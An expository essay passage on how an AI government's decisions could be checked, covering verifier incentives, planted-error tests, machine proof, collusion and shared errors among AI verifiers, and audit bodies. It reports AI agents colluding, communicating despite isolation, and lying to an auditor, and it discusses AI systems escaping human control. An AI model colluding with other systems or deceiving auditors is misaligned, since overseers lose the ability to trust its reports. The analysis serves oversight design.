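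Another option is to have several verifiers report at the same time and pay them when their reports match. But they can always agree on an answer in advance. The authority that collects the reports may help them do so if it prefers a particular result, so citizens would then have to check the authority.

### If the verifiers are AI systems

Strulovici's results concern agents whose preferences don't depend on the fact under investigation. Some AI verifiers would fit that description closely. If developers trained a system to write reports that human raters like, it would learn to please raters whether or not the justification was sound. Training on cases with known answers ties the reward to the truth, and might produce a verifier more like Hurwicz's intervenors, but citizens could not assume that it had done so. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, some models shifted their estimates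 towards an outcome they preferred while describing those estimates as honest.

Bribery also requires one party to give the other something of value. An AI verifier has no bank account, and its operators could block its messages to other systems and erase its memory after each case. Two verifiers that checked each other's work could still trade leniency without money, and evidence on AI collusion can help show whether current models would do so. If an AI system doesn't care about anything its operators can take away, they can't deter it with fines or other punishments, though it might also be hard to bribe.

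AI investigations might be very cheap, which would lengthen the chain. If an investigation cost a thousandth of the largest reward instead of a tenth, and still succeeded half the time, the required rewards would pass the ceiling only after about 13,800 links. The theorem would still apply to perfectly rational monitors, but it would be less alarming in practice unless AI verifiers were much better than people at reasoning backwards from remote possibilities.

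A few honest verifiers could lead many dishonest ones to report truthfully. If everybody knows that an honest verifier will examine the case later, the authorities can pay earlier verifiers according to whether their reports agree with the later one. Strulovici notes that this can work even if the later verifier is only possibly honest, as long as the rewards and punishments grow as the chance of honesty shrinks. If that chance is one in twenty, they would need to be roughly twenty times as large. But an honest verifier's report has no effect on other verifiers who are certain that everyone is corrupt. Citizens with the same belief can reasonably ignore official findings about evidence that nobody can recheck, so two of them may keep disagreeing about a decision no matter how many investigations there are.

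### Testing verifiers with planted errors

An overseer who cannot judge a verifier's work can still test whether the verifier finds errors the overseer already knows about. The economist David Rahman developed this idea in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The 2010 working paper of the same name begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

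The same method could apply to official justifications. Suppose an inspectorate plants an error in one file out of ten, and reading a file properly costs the verifier €50 in effort. Under Rahman's formula, the inspectorate pays €500 for catching a planted error and €55.56 for passing a file without one. A verifier who passes every file unread, or rejects every file unread, earns an average of €50 a file. One who reads the files earns an average of €100 a file but spends €50 in effort, which leaves the same €50, so raising both payments slightly makes reading the better choice.

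Many organisations already test their staff with planted cases. Rahman cites American airport security, which projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and police departments that dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Audit bodies and random sampling schemes could use planted cases too.

Ann's contract has a flaw if someone else might also take money. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it. Rahman's model avoids this problem because the prospect of inspection keeps the worker honest. But an AI government could make mistakes in files where nobody had planted one, and its verifier should not lose money for finding them. A safer scheme would pay the verifier only for files whose answers the inspectorate already knew, mixed in with the others so that the verifier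 could not tell them apart. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mixes in images of known quality in this way.

Rahman acknowledges that the scheme breaks down if the worker tells the monitor which errors are deliberate. Strulovici objects that the person who plants the errors may also collude with the agent under inspection. An AI government that ran its own tests would be both planting the errors and under inspection. It could warn a friendly verifier, or claim that a real flaw, once caught, had been a test. The inspectorate should therefore be independent, and it could lodge a sealed list of its planted errors with a court before each round.

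Citizens would then have to trust the inspectorate, but its job is easier than the verifier's. It only has to remember which errors it planted, whereas the verifier has to judge unfamiliar reasoning. The more serious limit is that people can plant only errors they can think of. If the AI government makes subtler mistakes, a verifier could catch every planted error and still miss the real ones.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

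Suppose now that the verifiers are honest but disagree about whether the money should go to Denmouth. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone without expert knowledge could reasonably trust one of them over the other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, identified five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

- the arguments the experts give, including how they answer each other;
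- agreement from other experts;
- assessments by people who judge expertise, including formal qualifications;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past record.

Laypeople can rarely evaluate the arguments directly, because many of the premises are accessible only to experts. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater knowledge, though he warns that quick and polished replies may show only that an expert witness is well coached. Such replies would be even weaker evidence of knowledge from an AI system that can produce a fluent reply to anything.

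Counting experts can also mislead. Suppose that each of two verifiers accepts 80% of sound justifications and 20% of unsound ones, and that a citizen starts out thinking that a justification is equally likely to be sound or unsound. One acceptance raises the probability that it is sound to 80%. A second, independent acceptance raises it to about 94%. But if the second verifier merely copies the first, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds evidence only if

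P(second accepts | first accepts, sound) > P(second accepts | first accepts, unsound)

On Goldman's argument, a second verifier must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong, though it need not be wholly independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument and says that the formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Two copies of a program that always return the same verdict fail Goldman's condition, so the second gives a citizen no new evidence, whatever the merits of the dispute about human experts.

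Outsiders can more easily investigate a verifier's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A citizen who knows nothing about cancer can still use that information. Such information helps less if a whole profession shares the bias, as it might if every available AI verifier came from companies that also sold systems to the government.

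Goldman considers track records the best evidence because anyone will later be able to check some claims that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who knows no astronomy can therefore confirm that an astronomer is repeatedly right, and can then extend some trust to the people that astronomer trains or recommends. Qualifications alone would not end the regress, because someone has to judge the institution that awards them.

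Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that such criteria can help someone who doesn't already know whom to trust. He accepts that people use them, but argues that they only extend existing trust to new sources. Applying them more deeply takes expertise that laypeople lack. For example, climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. Scientists do rely heavily on one another, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell whether they do so too much.

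Levy's objection is strong against counting experts and judging debates, but weaker against a record of simple predictions. If independent doctors examined benefit claimants six months after the forecasts about them, citizens could see whether a verifier had correctly identified which forecasts would fail. Citizens could still learn little from that record about how well the verifier reads a statute. A dishonest verifier might also be careful only where people would later learn the truth.

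### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, computers can take over much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in full detail. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researchers Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Gil Kalai, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*, reported that month that the proof passed Lean. Mathematicians could therefore accept that the proof's steps were valid without trusting the AI system's honesty or competence.

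Like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, a proof checker works regardless of anyone's motives. The proof also remains available for anyone to recheck, and Strulovici found that even self-interested verifiers could be truthful under that condition.

Some trust is still necessary. The kernel could contain a mistake, although it is small enough for specialists to examine, and other programmers can write their own checkers for comparison. It is harder to be sure that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a law guarantees every household a minimum income, and an AI government proves that its benefit rules comply. If its formal definition of "household" leaves out lodgers, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Someone has to compare the definitions with the law, though that may mean reading one page rather than a proof many thousands of lines long.

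Proof would be useful for the parts of government that already work like calculations. An AI government could prove that its software applies the statutory benefit formula correctly for every possible income and family size, though not that a claimant's recorded income is right. Such a proof would give more assurance about the software than checking a sample of the government's 200,000 claims.

Most policy reasons are even less suited to proof. In the flood rationale, Lean could confirm that 2% of 6,200 homes is 124, but not that the river has a 2% chance of overtopping the wall. People also don't share axioms from which to derive how much a broken promise to Carrow matters. A government could list such claims as assumptions and obtain a valid proof of its conclusion, but citizens would then need a verifier for the assumptions.

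## Collusion and shared errors among AI systems

A government could ask several AI systems to check a proof's assumptions. Suppose five AI verifiers examine the claim that the river has a 2% yearly chance of overtopping the wall in Denmouth. The river records support only 0.4%. At 0.4%, new defences would spare about 25 homes a year in Denmouth, fewer than the 29 they would spare in Carrow. All five verifiers accept the 2% figure anyway. Citizens see five approvals, which could have come about in four ways.

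| Kind of failure | How the five came to approve | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | They exchanged messages and agreed to approve | Keeping them apart; rewarding one that reports the agreement |
| Tacit coordination | Each learned from earlier cases that the others repay leniency | One-off assignments with no memory of earlier partners |
| Capture | The government chose, trained or paid them in a way that favours approval | Giving someone else control over choosing and training them |
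| Correlated error | Each worked alone and made the same mistake about the river | Using verifiers that make different mistakes |

Explicit agreement and tacit coordination are both collusion. Capture is too if the verifier knowingly goes along with the government, but a government could also train a verifier to be lenient without any agreement between them. Correlated error involves no coordination, and threats and rewards do little to reduce it because the verifiers are already trying to find the mistake.

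AI systems have already coordinated, both with and without messages. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and that many had acted together (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Much simpler programs have coordinated without communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude.

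### Whether designers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in the report *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that several highly capable AI systems would not inevitably act as one, contrary to what many people who worry about advanced AI assume. He argues that collusion needs favourable conditions, whoever the participants are. It is easier when they are few and alike, can talk freely, and deal with each other repeatedly, and when the scheme can survive a few defections.

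Designers can make collusion harder by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting what the systems can say to one another, and having each make a single decision with no memory of earlier ones. They can also set up the process so that one honest objection is enough to defeat an attempt to collude. Drexler adds that most of these choices make sense for other reasons. Anyone who wanted good answers would have several systems propose competing answers and others look for faults in them.

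Suppose each of 20 critics has an independent 10% chance of exposing a bad justification that the others have agreed to pass. The collusion will go unexposed about 12% of the time, compared with 81% if there are only two critics. But a government that reviews every justification that draws an objection will also review many sound ones. If each critic independently objects to 5% of sound justifications, at least one of the 20 will object to about 64% of them. A government could handle the extra reviews for a few flood decisions a year, but 200,000 sound benefit decisions would lead to about 128,000 unnecessary reviews.

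Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, replied that Drexler underestimates the systems. If 20 systems far more intelligent than their overseers would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will look for a way to cooperate, and may find one that the designers never considered. Even two systems with unrelated goals could both benefit from escaping human control and dividing what they gained. They might not need to negotiate, because each could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to do the same. Humans could not take part in this cooperation, because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning well enough to know which to trust.

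Giving AI systems opposed goals would reliably prevent collusion only if the goals were exact opposites, so that whatever one system gained the other lost. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods give designers that much control. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but questions whether they could do enough to protect people from the stronger systems that would soon follow.

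Drexler answered that he had claimed only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion. One failed arrangement does not refute this, and anyone who dismisses the whole approach needs a reason to think that every arrangement would fail. He also rejected the idea that the systems are minds with their own plans. A system could be superhuman at finding errors in flood forecasts without having any goal that outlasts the task, and it would then have nothing to gain from colluding.

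Drexler's logic is right, but his claim is too weak to reassure citizens. They need to know whether their own government's verifiers are colluding, and they can't infer that their government has a safe arrangement just because one exists somewhere.

A middle view holds that Drexler is right about large groups of carefully designed systems and Yudkowsky is right about unrestricted contests between two. On this view, two systems become almost certain to collude as they grow more capable, because each has to win over only one other and no third system can spoil the agreement. That would be a reason not to rely solely on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, even if it works well with current models.

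Much of the dispute over collusion depends on whether the systems care about anything beyond the case they are working on, since otherwise they have no reason to conspire. If they do care, it matters how well each can predict the others without talking to them, which is presumably easiest for copies of the same system, and whether the overseer would recognise a truthful defector. Suppose one verifier reports that a flood forecast is wrong and 19 others defend it fluently. If nobody can tell who is right, the objection will probably fail, so a system that might have gained by exposing the others has no reason to try.

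### When the government supplies its own checkers

An AI government that ran its own verifiers would control most of Drexler's conditions. It would decide which systems could exchange messages, how much they remembered and who received their objections. If it also trained the verifiers, it could reward them for approving its decisions and would not need to collude with them.

Buying verifiers from outside companies would help only partly. A company that wants the government to renew its contract has a reason to supply a lenient product, and five companies might all build their products on the same underlying model. A body independent of the government would therefore have to choose the verifiers and receive their objections directly. The inspectorate that plants test errors or a court could do this.

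In Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, AI systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, but people choose between them. An AI government lacks this safeguard because it makes the choice itself, so Drexler's argument supports it less strongly than it supports a set of AI advisers.

### Keeping the price of a bribe secret

A verifier and a government that would both gain from colluding still have to agree on terms. In *Making Corruption Harder*, the economists Ortner and Chassang (2017) show that an authority can disrupt this bargaining by giving monitors different incentives and keeping the differences secret.

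In a simple version of their model, a criminal gains €30,000 from an offence and loses €100,000 if the monitor reports it. The monitor can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. The authority has a 30% chance of discovering this, and if it does, the monitor loses their wage. A monitor who earns *w* therefore expects to lose 0.3*w* by taking a bribe, and will accept any larger bribe. If everyone earns the same, the criminal knows exactly how much to offer. The authority can then deter the crime only if 0.3*w* is at least €30,000, so it must pay every monitor at least €100,000.

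Suppose instead that the authority pays €100,000 to 30% of monitors and nothing to the rest, and that the criminal cannot tell them apart. (The model assumes that monitors could earn nothing elsewhere, so these payments are best read as premiums on top of ordinary pay.) A tiny bribe would win over the 70% who have nothing to lose, but the other 30% would report the criminal, whose expected loss of €30,000 would cancel the gain from the crime. A bribe large enough for every monitor would also cost €30,000. Either way, the crime no longer pays, and the average premium has fallen from €100,000 to €30,000. A finer spread of premiums would reduce the average to about €16,800. The authority saves more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the crime.

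Ortner and Chassang compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who might be facing such an officer must choose between a bribe that is too expensive and one that may lead to arrest.

Secretly varying monitors' pay can also backfire. Monitors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and the criminal cannot see this either. If most of them dislike it strongly, varying their pay makes a few cheap to bribe, and the criminal gains more from these few than the authority gains from making others more expensive. An authority that doesn't know whether this is the case can compare monitors who already have different incentives. Ortner and Chassang prove that, if the budget and everything else stay the same, a small shift towards the incentives under which monitors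 report more crime will reduce crime.

AI verifiers don't earn wages, but an authority can vary how closely it checks them instead. An inspectorate could recheck some verifiers' verdicts often and others' rarely, and withdraw any verifier it caught approving a bad justification. This would deter only a verifier that cared about staying in service. The inspectorate would also have to detect some bad justifications on its own. Ortner and Chassang make the same assumption, which lets them avoid the endless chain of monitors in Strulovici's theorem.

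Secrecy is harder to maintain with software. The scheme works because monitors know their own incentives and cannot prove them to the criminal, but a government that hosts a verifier could read its instructions. The inspectorate can't fix this by also hiding each verifier's level of scrutiny from the verifier itself, because all verifiers would then accept the same bribe. Verifiers would therefore have to run on computers that the government cannot inspect.

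### Borrowing from cartel law

One of the main ways competition authorities break up secret agreements between companies is by offering leniency to the first company to confess. Each member of a cartel therefore has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI systems. The first system to report an agreement would escape punishment, and dedicated whistleblower systems would earn rewards for reports that an overseer confirmed.

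They also adapt two preventive measures. Regulators rotate their staff so that inspectors don't adopt the views of the companies they inspect. A government's overseers could change the versions of the AI verifiers and the partners each verifier works with. Auctioneers use sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut the others before they notice. AI verifiers could submit sealed verdicts, so that none of them could wait to see whether the others had kept to an agreement.

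*Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether rules could stop AI agents acting as companies from quietly dividing a simulated market between them. Severe collusion developed in 50% of 90 runs without rules. A written constitution only reduced this to 44.4%, but public rules backed by fines reduced it to 5.6%. An enforcer in that market could look for collusion in the pattern of sales. When AI reviewers approve a government's justification, their approvals contain no comparable sign, because an enforcer would first have to know that the justification was bad.

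Rotation may be less effective for AI systems than for people. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that AI agents went on colluding after researchers removed the reward for it and replaced their partners. Erasing their memory seems to help more. In a small exploratory test on a single model, GPT-6-Luna, agents with a history of collusion accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without the log that should have supported them, while agents with no memory of earlier rounds accepted 5 of 60. The colluding agents told an auditor that the log had not arrived, so an audit that asked verifiers what evidence they had seen would have exposed them, though other agents might lie.

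Several of the tools work badly without a stable, identifiable offender. Investigators can often trace a cartel to particular managers, but they may be unable to tell which part of an AI system's training produced a collusive result, or which of several systems was responsible. A penalty could then fall on a developer who did nothing to cause the collusion. Developers can also copy a penalised system, change it slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much a system must change before it counts as a different one.

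Another problem with leniency is that a system can confess only if it knows it has been colluding. A system that learned through trial and error to go easy on other systems may have no such knowledge. Generous rewards for confession could also encourage systems to take turns colluding and reporting each other.

Perhaps the hardest problem is telling coordination from similarity. Two verifiers with the same training data may approve the same bad forecasts without any contact, which would look like collusion. Because software can be rerun, an inspectorate could partly separate the two explanations by giving each verifier the same justification again, in isolation and with its memory cleared. If the approvals disappeared, contact or shared history probably caused them. If they persisted, the inspectorate could present the same reasoning as the work of an opposition party. A verifier that then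 found the mistake would appear to be favouring the government, while one that missed it again would more likely be unable to detect it. These tests would be less informative if the verifier could recognise them.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose that each of *K* verifiers errs with probability ε. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from case to case, and Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use the standard formula for its variance:

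ε(1−ε)[1+(K−1)ρ]/K

If the share of verifiers that err has a low variance across cases, a minority of similar size errs each time and the majority outvotes it. With a high variance, the verifiers are usually right together and sometimes wrong together. If each verifier errs 20% of the time, the variance is 0.16 for a single verifier and 0.032 for five whose errors are independent (ρ = 0). When the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.134 for five verifiers and still 0.128 for a hundred.

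The formula does not give the majority's error rate, which also depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 because all five verifiers are right or wrong together in 80% of cases and err independently in the rest. The majority will then be wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 6% for independent verifiers. Correlation increases unanimous mistakes much more, from 0.03% of cases to 16%.

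Dividing *K* by the expression in square brackets gives a rough measure of how many independent verifiers a panel is worth. Five verifiers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more verifiers cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 in this example.

### What researchers have measured

AI models share more errors as they become more capable, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement and score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this basic measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident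 it was.

Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The data came from multiple-choice tests, though, and the study does not establish why the mistakes converged.

Experiments on panels of AI judges suggest that shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about reasoning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A verifier does something similar when it checks an inference in an official justification. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the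 time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Even unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. On the first set, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure, but the comparison favours them because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

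Newer and more accurate models still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models come from different companies and were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the panel of three was worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their errors were about as correlated as those of several models from Google, so choosing models from different companies made little difference.

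Using AI systems of different designs may not reduce shared errors much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They took 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes and asked three ordinary language models to judge the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. However, many of these cases were ambiguous, and where several people had rated a case, they had usually disagreed.

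Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate these correlations. If the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the answers and found that the correlation hardly changed, but their panel consisted of weaker models that were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges that are wrong in only 8% of cases, mistakes in 3% of the answer key could account for a large part of their apparent errors. The correlation of 0.56 may therefore be too high, but the true figure would have to be much lower for three judges to be worth nearly as much as three independent ones.

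### Choosing verifiers that fail differently

Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%. The mixed panel did best on another set of questions, about the safety of AI answers. The most varied panel therefore doesn't always give the most accurate vote. But a weaker model that detects errors the stronger ones miss could still be useful if a single verifier can trigger a review without winning a vote.

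A verifier also needs to make different mistakes from the government. If both rely on the same faulty idea about rivers, the government will use it in the forecast and the verifier will find the forecast convincing. Goel and colleagues found a related bias when they asked nine AI judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model's answers right 67% of the time.

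The inspectorate could measure how similar the verifiers are by planting errors in the files they check. It would record which errors each verifier missed and choose a group whose misses overlapped as little as possible. It could also give the same files to copies of the government's own system, without saying where the files came from, and reject verifiers that missed the same errors as those copies. Two verifiers that looked independent in these tests might still both miss kinds of errors that nobody had thought to plant.

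## Expert audit bodies

An expert audit body would employ hydrologists, lawyers, statisticians and software engineers, and have legal power to demand the government's records. These specialists might notice errors that several AI systems all miss, because people learn about rivers or benefit law differently from how a language model does. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. It adds that a system can be auditable without being explainable. Outsiders can test a system whose inner workings nobody understands if they can get its documents, data and logs.

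### What the auditors would do

An audit of the AI government's 200,000 yearly benefit decisions might have four stages.

1. The auditors receive the case files, the logs of what the system did, a working copy of every version that made decisions, and the results of the government's own tests. They can also question the engineers who maintain the system.
2. They compare facts in the files with outside records, rerun the stored versions, and resubmit some claims with one detail changed. They check that the evidence cited in each rationale exists, and compare old forecasts with what happened.
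3. They show a draft to the government, which can correct factual mistakes but cannot change the conclusions. They then publish their findings, the evidence, and a description of anything they had to leave out.
4. After an adverse finding, the government has a deadline for correcting the system and reopening the affected claims. If it misses the deadline, a court can enforce it.

The decision to move €40 million from Carrow to Denmouth would need a different kind of audit, because the auditors could not compare it with thousands of similar cases. They would count the homes, rerun the river model with other assumptions, and ask for the list of towns the government considered and rejected. They would also have to finish before the money moved. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit starts only after a system is in use, harm can spread before anyone corrects it.

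### Courts that defer to an audit

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) works out how American courts could use such audits. They have long struggled to review agencies that know more than judges do. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges have mostly responded by checking procedure: whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. These requirements accumulated, and revising a single limit on air pollution recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

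Caputo calls each historical compromise between expert government and outside control a "settlement", and proposes a fourth for agencies that use AI. This settlement would have three legal parts and would keep human officials responsible for those agencies, so an AI government would go further than Caputo proposes.

The first is a Model and System Dossier, a file the agency would have to keep for every AI system it relies on. It would record what the system decides and how much discretion people retain, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and how the agency watches for declining performance. It would also contain a log of changes, the names of the responsible officials, and any limits a supplier places on disclosure. Higher stakes would require more detail, so the file for a system that sorts incoming mail could be much shorter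 than the file for one that refuses disability benefits.

The second part covers updates. Suppose that, after retraining, the benefit system relies mainly on medical evidence instead of a claimant's work history. It might approve the same share of claims as before, but claimants would need different documents. Caputo would treat this as a material change, and the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. A change in approval rates, in the treatment of particular groups or in the basic design could also qualify.

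Under the third part, *deference to audit*, judges presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency has kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the auditing standards. An agency that skipped this work faces more sceptical review. Caputo prefers this to asking the agency for a convincing explanation, which might not be sincere.

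Judges would not do the technical checking themselves. Caputo divides it among three layers:

- **Internal audit units** inside each agency would maintain the dossier and run the tests. They would know the system best, but might lack independence or share the blind spots of the team that built it.
- **External government auditors**, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would investigate failures and check whether the internal units were doing their job.
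- **A central review office** would concentrate on systems that affect many people or make high-stakes decisions. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, so this office would still have plenty to do.

The presumption is the weak point. A court would check whether a proper audit took place, not whether the decision was correct. If the auditors missed an error, their approval would help protect it. A claimant could still search the dossier for a specific flaw and win by pointing to it, but a person who has just lost a disability benefit is unlikely to have a statistician. The presumption also gives the government a strong reason to want lenient auditors.

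Caputo accepts that the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what government does. Benefit decisions look promising by this standard. If auditing the benefits system cost €2 million, that would be €10 for each of 200,000 claims, and the next audit could reuse many of the same tests. Flood decisions look less promising, because each river needs its own model and auditors would have to repeat much of the work.

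If a system fails an audit, setting aside all its decisions could leave hundreds of thousands of people waiting, including many the fault did not affect. Caputo suggests that courts could often leave the decisions in force while the agency repairs the system, and cancel them if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

### What audit offices have found

Several countries already have external audit bodies. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and performance, published an audit of nine algorithms used in public administration. Three met all of its basic requirements. The other six fell short, exposing the government to risks that included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over an algorithm's performance.

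A failed requirement doesn't prove that an algorithm made bad decisions. An organisation that never tested for bias may have an unbiased algorithm, though it has no grounds for saying so. The audit also can't show how common such failures are, because its nine systems were hand-picked. But it did find faults that the responsible bodies had not fixed, and it found them with ordinary methods. An auditor doesn't need to be more intelligent than an algorithm to notice that nobody ran a test.

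Auditors also need to know which systems exist. In 2024 the same office counted 433 AI systems at 70 Dutch government organisations and found only about 5% of the systems in the public register of algorithms. The GAO reported in 2023 that 15 of 20 American agencies had given incomplete or inaccurate information about their uses of AI. Verma and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers, who often treat documentation as slow and optional. An AI government could log everything automatically, so lack of time would be no excuse, but auditors would still need a way to confirm that the logs were complete.

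### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once:

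- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These visits were the *back-checks*.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the back-checks.

In the unreformed group, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found that about 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain their false reports under the old one.

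Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because accurate reports posed the greatest risk to them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment did not measure how much each contributed. The package would also have to be adapted for an AI government. The regulator in Gujarat was independent of the plants, but an AI government might control the central pool, the assignment of auditors and the back-checks for its own audits. Parliament would have to fund the pool directly, and someone outside the AI government would have to run the lottery that assigns auditors.

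The back-checks also relied on a second engineer being able to probe the same chimney. Auditors of an official justification could similarly have the homes in Denmouth recounted, but no instrument could settle a disagreement among them about whether the river model had made a sound inference.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A company that builds powerful AI is a closer analogy for an AI government than a factory is, because the company understands its systems better than outsiders do and controls most of the evidence about them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

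Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators would instead see that evidence and report their conclusions to the public. An AI government could make the same argument about tax enforcement or national security. METR was the first evaluator to start at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

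The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's position at Anthropic, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. The other two columns below come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce).

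| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
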